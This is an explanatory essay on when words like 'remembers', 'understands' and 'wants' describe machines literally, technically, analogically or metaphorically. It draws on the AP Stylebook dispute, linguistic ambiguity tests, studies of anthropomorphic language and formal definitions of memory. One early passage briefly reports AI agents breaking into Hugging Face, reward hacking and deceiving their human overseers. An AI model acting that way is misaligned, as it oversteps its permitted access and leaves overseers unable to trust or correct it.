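# Mental words for machines: when "remembers", "understands" and "intends" are literal, analogical or metaphorical

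## What is in dispute when a machine is said to remember or understand

Mental words, such as *remember*, *understand*, *intend* and *want*, are ordinarily used to describe minds. People often apply them to machines too, saying that a phone remembers a password or that a chatbot understands a question despite a typing error. Some of these sentences trouble nobody, but others strike many people as mistakes, cases of anthropomorphism (the attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human). Whether a given attribution is a mistake has to be shown in each case, and there is little agreement about how to show it.

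### The Associated Press and its critics

On September 23, 2026, the Associated Press (AP), whose Stylebook many newsrooms follow, posted on X that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand". It told writers to avoid language that gives the systems human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collects the replies. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed to an AP film review in which the robot Optimus Prime mourns and loves, and wrote that "we routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment". Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, answered that AIs clearly think and understand. Ball added that any definition of "think" is flawed if it excludes entities able to solve Millennium Problems on their own. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make metaphysical claims so confidently.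 All three work for AI developers, but the soundness of their arguments doesn't depend on that.

Meir had already announced much the same rule in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, when the AP first gave journalists guidance on covering AI. The AP Stylebook's *AI* entries explain that the systems have no thoughts or feelings but can respond in ways that give the impression that they do. In the 2026 post, the AP added wanting and understanding to the list. This is a larger step than it may seem, because people show that they understand something largely by what they can do with it. A machine's performance therefore bears much more directly on whether it understands than on whether it feels.

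The AP, Shevlin and Ball are arguing about different things, though they seem to be in the same dispute. The AP is concerned with what is true. Its first sentence states a fact about AI systems, and its second gives advice based on that fact.

Shevlin does not dispute the fact, only the step from it to the advice. That step depends on what a speaker commits to by using a word. Someone could agree with the AP that no computer understands anything, and with Shevlin that "the computer understands" is a harmless thing to write. The film review is a weak example, because readers know that Optimus Prime is fictional and so don't take the reviewer literally. Readers of a news story about a chatbot have no such convention and may well take "understands" at face value. This is presumably why the AP would have journalists "explain what a system does", as quoted in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't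 Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026). The general point still holds. The AP Stylebook's entry on ChatGPT mentions how the program "reaches conclusions", and no sensible reader takes the AP to have conceded that ChatGPT thinks.

Two weeks before the post, Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, had argued for caution because words such as "wanting" can introduce unstated assumptions about sentience. Olson was writing about a break-in by OpenAI's software agents at Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had retold as a story in which agents "felt" frustration and "sacrificed" themselves. OpenAI attributed the break-in to extreme persistence on difficult tasks together with reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. Yet Olson also reports that the agents "deceived their human overseers". In the ordinary sense,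 to deceive someone is to deliberately make them believe something false. Either Olson is being inconsistent, or some mental words can accurately describe a machine while others cannot. The second reading is more charitable, but it requires an account of how the two kinds of words differ.

Ball disputes the AP's fact, but the argument depends on the meaning of a word. The Millennium Problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents running on an internal model reached the proof some 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to put it into a form that a computer could check. The machines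 produced the mathematics, but "on their own" is a little generous, because researchers moved agents over from other problems, prompted them with an earlier result on a related equation, and passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both autonomous and working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

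The proof shows that the machine thinks only if thinking means reasoning that arrives at new and correct results. Someone who believes thinking requires a felt point of view can accept every line of the proof and still deny that the machine thinks. Ball considers this second definition a bad one. That may be right, but establishing it would take an argument about what people use the word "think" for, which a theorem about fluids cannot provide. Ball's reply also covers only two of the AP's four verbs, leaving out feeling and wanting.

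People can seem to disagree about whether AI "wants" anything when they only mean different things by the word. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* traces three senses of the English verb: to lack, to need (a motor wants a tune-up) and to desire. Cheung quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who sets felt urges aside and means by an AI's wants "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". If the AP meant felt desire, its claim that "AI systems do not want" and Gowers's claim that "AI systems have wants" can both be true. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, find the same problem with "reasoning" and "understanding", which authors in different disciplines use in different ways, often without saying so.

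Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, gives a good reason to think the dispute is about more than words. People who say that AI cannot really think go on to conclude that it will never discover anything new, or that it cannot plan and so cannot be very dangerous. These predictions can be wrong. Someone who hears that a chatbot cares, and expects it to behave as a caring person would, is also making a prediction that can be wrong. The choice of sense matters because hearers draw such conclusions from it.

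### Six uses of a mental word

In a literal use, a word has its ordinary meaning, and the sentence is true only if its subject has the property the word names. For example, "remembers" is literal in "The widow remembers her wedding", so the sentence is false if she has forgotten the day and is repeating what her daughter told her, even if the details are accurate.

A technical use is one in which a field has given the word its own definition. In computing, memory is whatever holds data for later retrieval, so "This disk has more memory than the old one" is true or false by that definition, whether or not the disk recalls anything. The definition retains some of the ordinary meaning, since a disk, like a person, keeps something from an earlier time that can make a difference later.

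Without that remainder, the use is purely formal, the limiting case of a technical use. The word names only an abstract structure and no longer means anything mental. Programmers produce such uses whenever they label part of a program. "UNDERSTAND runs before PRINT" may be a correct sentence about two blocks of code. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott observed that a researcher who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND could just as well name it G0034, and would then have to show that G0034 had anything to do with understanding. He called such hopeful labels "wishful mnemonics", and Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* extends the complaint to much of the field's present vocabulary, including "reasoning" and "chain of thought". The label changes nothing in the program but may well change what the programmer believes about it. *Anthropomorphism in the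 age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes this danger, but allows that mental terms are useful shorthand when their scope is explicit.

"The sea is angry tonight" is a metaphor. The speaker invites the hearer to see one thing in terms of another and does not claim that the sentence is literally true. A listener who objects that water has no temper has misunderstood the remark, but if the sea is flat calm, the listener can fairly object to it.

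"The dog is loyal" is different again, because the speaker means it as true. A dog cannot swear an oath or weigh its master's cause against a better one, as a loyal officer might, but it will give up food from others to stay with one person. A use is analogical if it is said to be true in a sense that is related to the ordinary one but different from it. Philosophers dispute whether there is such a sense, or whether the examples are all either literal uses or metaphors.

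Finally, a chess player warns a friend at the board, "It wants your queen." This is an as-if use, which describes the program as though it had a mental state, in order to predict or follow it, without asserting that it has one. The warning is good if the queen is in danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, dismiss the question whether the chess program Stockfish really wants to win as "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what one should predict. It is hard to see what difference it would make to the play of a program confined to a chessboard, but the objection is harder to dismiss for systems that can act in more ways.

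### The question in the middle

These uses range from the full human sense of a mental word to a purely formal one. The full human sense includes everything the word implies about people, some of which, such as felt experience or moral responsibility, need not apply to other things. The formal use is one a programmer can make true by typing a label. The AP's denial is most plausible when "understand" has the full human sense, while the opposite claim is easiest to defend when the word means almost nothing. The central question is whether such words can have a meaning that is more than a formal definition but less than the full human sense.

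A meaning of that kind would be useful only if it met two conditions. It must be possible for a machine to lack the property, or applying the word to a machine would convey no information about it. The word must also keep enough of its ordinary implications for a hearer to learn something. For example, a cook who understands a recipe can usually adapt it when the butter runs out. If "the program understands the recipe" gives a hearer no reason to expect anything similar, "the program contains the recipe" would be just as informative.

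Philosophers disagree about whether any mental descriptions of language models are true. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call those who think at least some are true inflationists, and those who deny it deflationists. These labels leave open in what sense the descriptions might be true. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes what may be a middle position. It holds that current models have substantial functional understanding within limited domains, as shown by how they generalize and reason in several steps, but lack the body, continuous learning and stable internal state that would support human-like, experiential understanding.

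Masley instead compares "understand" to "lift". Before there were machines, only people and animals lifted things, yet a forklift lifts a crate in exactly the same sense as a porter does. If "understand" works the same way, there is no need for a middle meaning, because the ordinary meaning was never as narrow as the AP supposes. The comparison shows how this could be true, but it doesn't show that "understand" is like "lift". Lifting a crate only requires raising it, whatever the porter feels, whereas understanding may depend on what the one who understands feels.

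### What a language model does

Much of the present argument concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train a language model to predict text, and it answers by producing one token after another. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model converts each of these into a longer list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic. At each layer a step called attention mixes into a token's vector some information from other tokens, so that the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. (Attention is a mental word too. Here it has a technical definition, as a weighted combination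 of vectors.) At the end the model yields a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The program selects a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again. A 300-word answer takes several hundred such runs.

A model's weights and its context window shape its output. The weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. In the first stage of training, the model processes a body of text that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm gradually changes the weights to make the correct next token more probable. Later stages use examples of good answers and human rankings of answers to turn a model that completes text into one that can hold a conversation. The context window is the text the model receives as input when it produces the next token: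 the user's question, the conversation so far, any supplied documents, and the part of the answer already written.

Many people conclude from this description that a language model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason or understand, an inference Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. It overlooks the later stages of training and mistakes the training objective for a complete description of what the system does. Good answers do not prove that a model understands either, because it can pass a test and then fail a trivially reworded version of it. Knowing the mechanism helps an inquirer decide where to look for evidence, but it does not settle what "understand" has to mean.

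### The order of judgement

When someone says of a chatbot, "It remembers my birthday," a correct date on the screen confirms the claim in some senses of "remembers" but is irrelevant in others. We therefore need to establish which sense is meant before testing the chatbot.

1. Find out which use the speaker is making of the word, partly from the setting and partly from what the speaker would go on to infer.
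2. See whether a technical definition makes the sentence true, and how much of ordinary remembering the definition keeps.
3. Consider what the sentence could convey as a metaphor.
4. Consider whether it could be true by analogy, in a sense related to the ordinary one but distinct from it.
5. Ask whether the ordinary sense was wide enough all along to cover things that are not human.
6. Remove human-specific content that does not belong, such as the fondness that remembering a birthday suggests in a friend. The critic John Ruskin's "pathetic fallacy", a name for the false appearance that strong feeling gives to things, is the classic warning here, and it has limits of its own.
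7. Test what remains against evidence about the machine. Memory, understanding and intention call for different evidence.
8. Choose words from which a reader will take that meaning and no more.

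## Telling which kind of use a sentence makes

Someone who says that a server remembered a date could be using the verb in any of the six ways, and may not be able to say which, since most people have never had to decide. Four tests can help identify the use: putting a person and the machine into one sentence, asserting the word and then denying it, working out what the word implies, and replacing it with a mechanical phrase. These tests concern the meaning of the sentence and can't show what the server is able to do.

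The first two come from linguistics, where they help to tell a word with two meanings from a word with one meaning that leaves something open. Zwicky and Sadock's *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them* (1973) gives an example of each. "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" leaves open whether she is older or younger than the speaker, but nobody concludes that "sister" has two meanings. In "They saw her duck", "duck" does have two meanings, a bird and a movement. If "remember" is like "sister", one meaning covers archivists and servers, just as Masley holds that one meaning of "lift" covers porters and forklifts. If it is like "duck", it has a different meaning for each. Zwicky and Sadock complain that philosophers keep inferring ambiguity merely because they can describe two ways of understanding a sentence. Describing an archivist's remembering and a server's in different terms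 is therefore not enough to show that "remember" has two meanings.

### Conjunction

"Morton tossed down his lunch" can mean that he ate it fast or that he threw it on the ground. "Morton and Oliver tossed down their lunches" can mean that both men ate or that both threw, but not that Morton ate while Oliver threw, except as a joke. The phrase occurs once and has to have the same meaning for both men. Zwicky and Sadock take the lack of a mixed reading as evidence that "tossed down" is ambiguous.

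By the same reasoning, "The archivist and the server both remembered the date" should sound like a pun if "remembered" means one thing for archivists and another for servers. It probably sounds fine to most people, or very slightly comic. But the test is too weak to show that the server remembers in exactly the same sense as the archivist.

One weakness of the test appears when one meaning of a word includes the other. "Dog" can mean any canine or only a male one, and "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" sounds normal whichever animals the two people saw, because the wide meaning fits them all. Zwicky and Sadock conclude that in such cases the test sentence always sounds normal, whether the word has one meaning or two. "Remember" may well be such a case. Suppose it has a thin meaning, to keep something from an earlier time and produce it later, and a fuller one that adds awareness of the past.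 The archivist remembers in both senses, so the thin meaning is true of both members of the pair and the sentence sounds normal.

Theorists also dispute whether the test works for polysemy, where one word has several related meanings. Many have concluded that it fails, because "The book on the shelf is a bestseller" sounds fine although a shelf holds a copy and a bestseller is a text. That would be a problem here, since any second meaning of "remember" is bound to be related to the first. Liebesman and Magidor (2022), in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*, reply that the example counts against the test only if it requires two meanings of "book". They hold that a text can itself be on a shelf, by way of a copy, so one meaning is enough. This defence saves the test but makes it much harder to use. Before drawing a conclusion from the example of the archivist and the server, we would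 have to know whether they require different meanings of "remembered", which is what we were using the test to find out.

An odd-sounding result proves little either. "*War and Peace* is well-written as is my last e-mail" sounds very odd, but Liebesman and Magidor point out that nobody blames an ambiguity. The sentence is odd because it mentions two such different things together, and an archivist and a server are almost as mismatched. People also don't always agree on what sounds odd. The philosopher Rumfitt hears something wrong with a sentence in which John knows both how to twitch his ears and that his mother dislikes it, but the philosopher Stanley doesn't. Linguists have disagreed about whether "John cut his arm with a knife and so did Harry" can report one accident and one deliberate act, and Zwicky and Sadock leave the case undecided.

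The test fails in a different way with figures of speech. "Irving has jumped into a pit of alligators and so has Gebhardt" cannot mean that Irving has taken a risky job and Gebhardt has literally jumped in with alligators. The test would therefore count the sentence as ambiguous, and since a sentence can be used for any number of metaphors, it would have infinitely many meanings. Zwicky and Sadock's explanation is that a speaker who uses a metaphor has openly stopped speaking literally, and hearers assume the speaker will continue that way for a while.

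If they are right, the order of the clauses can help. In "Astorville has about a million people in it, and so does Penntown", the claim about Astorville can be literal and the one about Penntown an exaggeration, but not the other way round. With a truly ambiguous phrase such as "tossed down", both clauses must use the same sense, whichever comes first. So it is worth trying a doubtful sentence in both orders. "The archivist remembered the date, and so did the server" sounds much the same with the server first, which is slight evidence that the server's remembering is not a metaphor.

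### Denial

The denial test is meant for words like "dog", where the conjunction test is useless. "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch" can be true, because the first "dog" covers both sexes and the second means only males. "That lion isn't a lion; it's a lioness" is a contradiction, so "lion" has no separate meaning restricted to males.

Most hearers would understand "The server remembers the date, but it doesn't remember it; it has it on file", though it may sound a little smug. "The forklift lifts the crate, but it doesn't lift it" is baffling, even if the speaker adds that the forklift uses hydraulics. On this evidence, "remember" is less like "lift" than Masley's comparison suggests. The test is fair only if the speaker leaves out the phrase "in one sense", because using it already assumes that the verb has two senses.

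"The sea is angry, but of course it isn't angry" also passes this test, though nobody supposes that "angry" has a special meaning for water. The same denial can follow a metaphor, an as-if description or a second meaning, so passing the test does not show which one the speaker had in mind. *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (Blog of the APA, 2024) raises a related difficulty. We can deny that ChatGPT "knows" anything in the sense in which people do, and go on using the word because it helps us write prompts and anticipate errors. We still have to say what we now mean by it, because the denial only rules out the ordinary meaning.

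### Inference

A better way to find out what someone means is to ask what they think follows from the sentence. If the archivist remembered the date, she once learned it, could have forgotten it, and was presumably aware of it when she wrote it down. Someone who says the server remembered the date will agree that the date got into it at some time and that a fault could have erased it, but probably not that the server was aware of anything. The consequences people accept and refuse show what they mean in some detail, whereas the tests from linguistics give only a yes or a no. Tech Policy Press applies this kind of reasoning to "ignore", which implies that whatever ignored something could also have paid attention to it. A writer who would not accept that about a chatbot should say that its answer did not follow the instruction.

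The questions need careful wording, because the consequences are usually described in mental words too. A programmer may agree that the server "learned" the date and could "forget" it, meaning only that one command writes the date and another deletes it. It is safer to ask whether there was a time before which the server could not have produced the date. A speaker may also reject a consequence because of what they believe about the facts. For example, someone who says the server could never have forgotten the date may just trust the backups.

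Asking the same questions about people helps avoid holding a machine to a standard that people do not meet. For example, an archivist who is asleep still remembers a date, though she is not aware of it, so remembering something does not require being aware of it at the time.

### Replacement

Finally, one can replace the mental word with a mechanical phrase and check what meaning is lost. Replacing "the server remembered the date" with "the server had stored the date and returned it" seems to lose nothing, which suggests that "remembered" was a technical term or a convenient shorthand. When something is lost, it matters what kind of thing it is. Replacing "the sea is angry" with a wave height loses the picture, while replacing "it wants your queen" with a list of the chess program's calculations loses a warning the player could use.

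Zwicky and Sadock describe a related test that uses near-synonyms. "He cooked her goose" can mean that he ruined her, but "He baked her goose" can only mean that he baked a goose, which shows that the first sentence contains an idiom. Phones "remember" passwords, but it would be strange to say that they "recollect" them and stranger still to say that they "reminisce" about them. "Remember" seems to have an established use for devices that its near-synonyms lack.

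A sentence can be true even if another description could replace it without losing anything. A physiologist could replace "the archivist remembered the date" with a long account of the archivist's synapses, but the archivist would still have remembered the date. Concluding that she hadn't would be another case of the redescription fallacy.

### Two sentences put to the tests

Suppose a friend recommends a chatbot by saying, "The model remembers your name." The program around the model saves the name and adds it to the context window at the start of each conversation.

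Suppose a friend recommends a model by saying that it remembers your name. "Your dentist and the model both remember your name" sounds slightly funny at most, and that may come from pairing a dentist with a model rather than from the verb. The friend can add that the model doesn't really remember, because the program gives it the name every time, without taking back the recommendation. The friend will agree that you once supplied the name, that the model will use it tomorrow and that deleting the note would stop this, but not that the model thinks of you between conversations. The most informative test here is to replace the verb. "Your name is in the model's context window" leaves out part of what the friend meant, since a document can contain your name and your sister's without using either. The friend also meant that the model will use your name properly, for instance by calling you by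 it and not by the name of the sister you also mentioned.

So the friend is not using "remembers" in the full human sense. It isn't a metaphor either, because the friend would admit to having been wrong if the model greeted you as a stranger. That leaves an as-if use or a thinner meaning, which could be a technical one, an analogical one, or the ordinary one, if that was thin all along. The four tests can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they would give much the same results for each.

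"AI needs data" is easier to classify. "The analyst and the AI both need data" is not a pun, and "AI needs data, but it doesn't need data" is a flat contradiction. The speaker accepts that a system without data will work badly or not at all, but not that it feels the lack. People who say that roses need water, or that a child needs vitamin D, accept and reject the same things. "Engineers cannot train an AI system without data" can replace the sentence without losing any meaning, and it also mentions the engineers. "Needs" is literal here, and there is nothing mental in it to remove. This verdict applies to the sentence and not to every use of the verb. If a companion app tells a lonely user that it needs them, the user may draw very different conclusions.

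### How writers use the words

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, with two colleagues, studied how journalists use mental verbs when writing about AI. They searched News on the Web, a collection of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries, for "AI" and "ChatGPT" together with verbs such as "needs", "learns", "means" and "understands". According to Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, they expected to find humanizing language everywhere but found that writers did not often pair these words. The pairs they did find were not always humanizing in context. For instance, "AI means longer queues at the help desk" would count as a pairing, but it doesn't say that a machine means anything. Mackiewicz describes the uses as lying on a spectrum. Forms of "learn" often appeared with "AI", and some readers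 would take them to describe humanlike learning while others would not. For this reason, Mackiewicz thinks strict lists of permitted and forbidden words, like the AP's rule, are a mistake. The researchers still share the AP's concern about humanizing language, and Aune prefers to say that ChatGPT "outputs text".

Somebody has to read the sentences to classify them, though a program can count pairs of words. For *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025), Shardlow, Williams and colleagues had three students spend about 100 hours each labelling sentences from 601 abstracts from a 2022 computational linguistics conference and 49 news articles from 2023. Two students labelled each document, and an academic settled their disagreements. They labelled sentences such as "We trained the model on the dataset" as having no anthropomorphism. "The model learnt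 the class labels" was ambiguous, because an expert would take it correctly but a novice might not. Sentences in which the model "understands", "says" or "knows" were explicit. Of the 4,340 sentences that made a claim, 77.0% had no anthropomorphism, 19.3% were ambiguous and 3.7% were explicit. The explicit share was 7.3% in the news articles and 2.9% in the abstracts.

Of the news articles, 88% contained at least one ambiguous or explicit sentence. This is compatible with the Iowa finding because the two studies counted different things. A single such sentence, in any wording, was enough to include an article in the 88%, whereas the Iowa group counted how often particular verbs accompany two particular names.

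The students labelled whole sentences, so *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports how strongly the presence of each word correlated with a label of ambiguous or explicit, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. "Learn" had the highest correlation, at 0.170, followed by "achieve" at 0.149. "Predict", "propose", "forgetting" and "suffer" were all below 0.1. These correlations are weak, and some may have little to do with the word itself. In an abstract, "propose" usually describes the researchers, and it may correlate with these labels because what they propose is so often a model that learns.

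A more serious problem is that the explicit label is defined as covering language that "unambiguously and erroneously" claims human capabilities for a model. The students therefore had to decide that a claim was false before they could apply the label, so their labels cannot be evidence that it is false. If some model does know something, a sentence that says so is not explicit anthropomorphism by this definition.

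Other annotators have found the borderline just as hard to draw. For *AnthroSet*, Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025) collected 600 phrases and sentences about AI from research abstracts, and had people with linguistic training judge whether each one humanized the system. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.39 and 0.22 on two samples, but rose to 0.92 and 0.60 when the researchers set aside every case that either annotator had called inconclusive. People agree fairly well about the clear cases, so they need help mainly with the unclear ones.

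Anthropomorphic language does seem to be growing in research papers. Shardlow and colleagues gave each abstract a score, counting an ambiguous sentence as half and an explicit one as one and taking the average, and trained programs to predict it. The best program's predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.52. When they scored the abstracts in the field's main archive by this method, they found a rise over time at every venue they examined. An earlier automatic measure, AnthroScore, works by hiding the system's name in a sentence and using a language model to calculate which pronouns would fit the gap:

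score = log [ P(he or she) / P(it or its) ]

The measure's results correlated with the human scores at only 0.19. As Lonke and colleagues explain, language models learn the patterns in the text they train on. The more often writers put AI terms next to mental verbs, the harder it is for this kind of measure to detect such sentences.

A rising score has more than one possible explanation. Researchers may have come to believe that their models have minds, or they may have adopted "learn" as a technical term, which adds half a point per sentence without any change in belief. Frequency cannot settle whether a use is literal, because a common phrase may be a technical term, a worn-out metaphor or literally true. Astronomers, like everyone else, say "the sun rises" without meaning that the sun moves around the Earth. Rare uses are no more likely to be figurative. Frequency can show that a word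 has acquired an established use, so a lexicographer who finds "learn" next to "AI" thousands of times has good reason to consider a new entry. The lexicographer would still have to read the sentences to write the definition, and someone else would have to find out whether any machine fits it.

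## Giving the word a technical definition

The surest way to make a definition fit machines is to write it with machines in mind, as engineers have done for "memory". Their definition describes how a system's output depends on its inputs and includes nothing mental.

### Memory as structure

Consider any system that receives an input, x, and produces an output, y. Its state, s, is the condition it is in when the input arrives. Two functions describe what it does:

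next state = g(s, x)

y = f(s, x)

A system has memory if its output can depend on earlier inputs as well as the present one. That is, two input histories that start from the same state and end in the same input can give different outputs.

Suppose that a thermostat switches a heater on when the temperature is below 19 degrees and off when it is above 21. In between, it leaves the heater as it was. The thermostat has two states, "on" and "off":

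- g(s, x) = on, if x is below 19
- g(s, x) = off, if x is above 21
- g(s, x) = s, if x is anywhere from 19 to 21

The output is simply the new state, so f(s, x) = g(s, x). These four histories all end at 20 degrees:

| Temperatures, in order | Heater at the end |
|---|---|
| 18, 20 | on |
| 22, 20 | off |
| 18, 22, 20 | off |
| 22, 18, 20.5, 20 | on |

A reading of 20 degrees isn't enough to tell whether the heater is on, because that depends on which threshold the room crossed last. There are two possibilities, so the thermostat stores one bit, a 0 or 1. A thermostat with one threshold, which turned the heater on below 20 degrees and off otherwise, would have no memory. It would also keep switching the heater on and off whenever the room hovered around 20, so designers use two thresholds.

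Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, work through much the same example with thresholds of 18 and 22 degrees, and they state that such a system "has memory". Its one bit holds no information about how long ago the room was cold, because if the same temperatures came along ten times as fast, the heater would go through the same changes ten times as fast. A counter for a garage with 100 spaces stores more. It needs 101 states, one for each possible number of cars, which takes seven bits, but it doesn't record which cars they are.

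An inspector can show that a device has memory without opening it, by finding one pair of histories like the first two in the table. Showing that a device has no memory is harder, because it might behave differently only after its thousandth reading. The inspector would have to look inside or know how many states the device could have.

### From store to memory

Computing used the more modest word "store" before it used "memory". In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that he never completed. Its "mill" did the arithmetic, and its "store" held the numbers on columns of wheels.

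The mathematician John von Neumann (1945) used the word "memory" in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which described an electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania was planning for the US Army. He compared the computer's parts with the nervous system. The arithmetic unit, the control unit and the memory together "correspond to the associative neurons", while the input and output correspond to the sensory and motor neurons. Because this comparison groups the memory with the arithmetic and control units, it does not match the machine's memory with human remembering in particular.

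Von Neumann listed eight needs for a memory, including storing a problem's instructions, its starting conditions and tables of functions. The first need comes from arithmetic. An adder uses each digit once, as it arrives, but a multiplier uses each digit of one number as many times as the other number has digits. With numbers of 30 binary digits, the multiplier must "remember" them for at least 30² = 900 steps of about a microsecond each, or a little less than a thousandth of a second.

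The simplest memory in the report is an element that stimulates itself, so that a single pulse keeps it active indefinitely. It has a second input for "clearing (forgetting)" the pulse. Like the thermostat, it stores one binary digit. Von Neumann used "memory" more narrowly than the formal definition does. He called a line of elements that holds each pulse for a fixed time and then passes it on "simply a delay organ", which becomes a memory only with equipment that sends the pulses round again until new ones replace them. The formal definition already counts the delay line as memory, along with a valley that echoes, because the present output of each depends on an earlier input.

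The report circulated widely and served as a primer for designers of later computers, which helped spread the word, though British engineers kept saying "store" for decades. The two functions came later. Lee and Seshia credit machines of this form to George Mealy, an engineer at Bell Labs, who described them in 1955.

People have since borrowed in the other direction, using computers to describe brains. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this comparison is now so familiar that people may take it for fact, although earlier writers compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery and to a piano. The comparison can make an argument about memory circular. If someone first describes human memory as storage and retrieval, and then observes that a computer also stores and retrieves, the likeness comes from their own description.

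### What follows from the definition

Some machines, such as the one-threshold thermostat, don't meet the formal definition, so saying that a machine does meet it is informative. An engineer who learns that a thermostat has memory knows that a test at 20 degrees is useless without a record of the earlier temperatures. But hardly any of the other conclusions people draw from "remembers" follow from the formal definition.

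If someone remembers that the room was cold, then it was cold. But the thermostat's bit can be "on" in a room that has never been cold, because it left the factory in that state or because someone held an ice cube to the sensor. The definition requires only that the past can affect the output, not that the state represents the past correctly or represents anything at all.

The difference does not have to be useful, either. If a valve sticks, so that its position at a given pressure depends on whether the pressure has been rising or falling, the valve has memory, even though the sticking is a fault. A thermostat with only one threshold has no memory by this definition, even if it records every temperature on a chip, as long as it never uses or displays the record. Most people would say that the temperatures are in its memory, and they may well be right by computing's other definition, which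 concerns holding data for later retrieval. Even technical uses of the word therefore need some care about which definition applies.

The same method works for words that seem much less suited to machines. In the theory of machine learning, "regret" is the amount by which a series of choices did worse than the best single choice would have done if repeated throughout. A program can have a large regret in this sense, and so can a gambler who feels no regret. Researchers use the definition to compare algorithms, but a large regret doesn't imply that anyone feels sorry.

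### McDermott's test

Both definitions provide a test for whether the word applies. McDermott (1976) complains in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that "wishful mnemonics" such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL come without such a test. In the central passage, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces, McDermott says that a researcher who uses such a name is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent. McDermott therefore advises calling the program's main loop G0034 instead.

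Changing a label in a program does not change what the program does, so the label is not evidence of what it does. If people find the program less impressive after the label is changed, the original word must have made it seem more impressive.

Suppose the program G0034 reads a story in which a man orders soup, pays and leaves, and it answers "the man" when someone asks who paid. If G0034 only looks for the word before "pays", few people will say it understands the story. If it also answers that the man probably ate the soup, which the story never mentions, and does as well with stories about trains and weddings, it has an ability that needs explaining whatever we call it. The thermostat easily passes the same test, because even if we call its memory G0034, whether the heater is on at 20 degrees still depends on which threshold the room crossed last.

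The test is about the burden of proof. It can't show that a program does not understand, and "until proven innocent" allows for one that does. It also can't settle what counts as part of understanding. Two people can agree on everything G0034 does and still disagree about what counts, as Ball and the AP might.

Names used outside a program can also mislead. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who revived McDermott's phrase, holds that such terms influence how general a system's abilities seem to people. Test names can mislead too. A high score on the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a well-known set of language tasks from 2018, is evidence of understanding only if the tasks require it.

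### Two meanings at once

Renaming works well for exposing an empty label, but it does little about a term that has a sound definition and still misleads people. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine such terms in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy is innocent when it is just the ordinary flexibility of words, but strategic when a speaker benefits from two meanings and can deny one of them. They use "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word so that it calls up its familiar meaning, while keeping the technical one to fall back on.

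"Introspection" is one of their examples. In a definition they discuss, a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model cannot report, even with access to the first model's training data. This definition is as checkable as the one for memory, but a reader will probably take the word to mean someone examining their own mind. Another example is the paper that popularized "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The text puts "reasoning" in quotation marks and leaves open whether the network is actually doing it, but the title uses the word without quotation marks in the phrase "Elicits Reasoning".

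The word "memory" also appears in Google's description of AI agents that "show reasoning, planning, and memory". Suppose a company buys such an agent after the seller truthfully says it has memory, meaning that it stores earlier instructions. The buyer expects it to notice when an old instruction no longer applies, as a human assistant who remembered the reason for the instruction would. If the agent follows the old instruction anyway, the seller can reply that "memory" only ever meant stored data, even though the buyer relied on the word's ordinary meaning.

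LaCroix and colleagues count polysemy as strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even when the speaker sincerely means only the technical sense. "Strategic" is a slightly odd word for this, but the definition avoids guessing at motives. They argue mainly from chosen examples, which show that the terms have two meanings but not how many readers take the wrong one.

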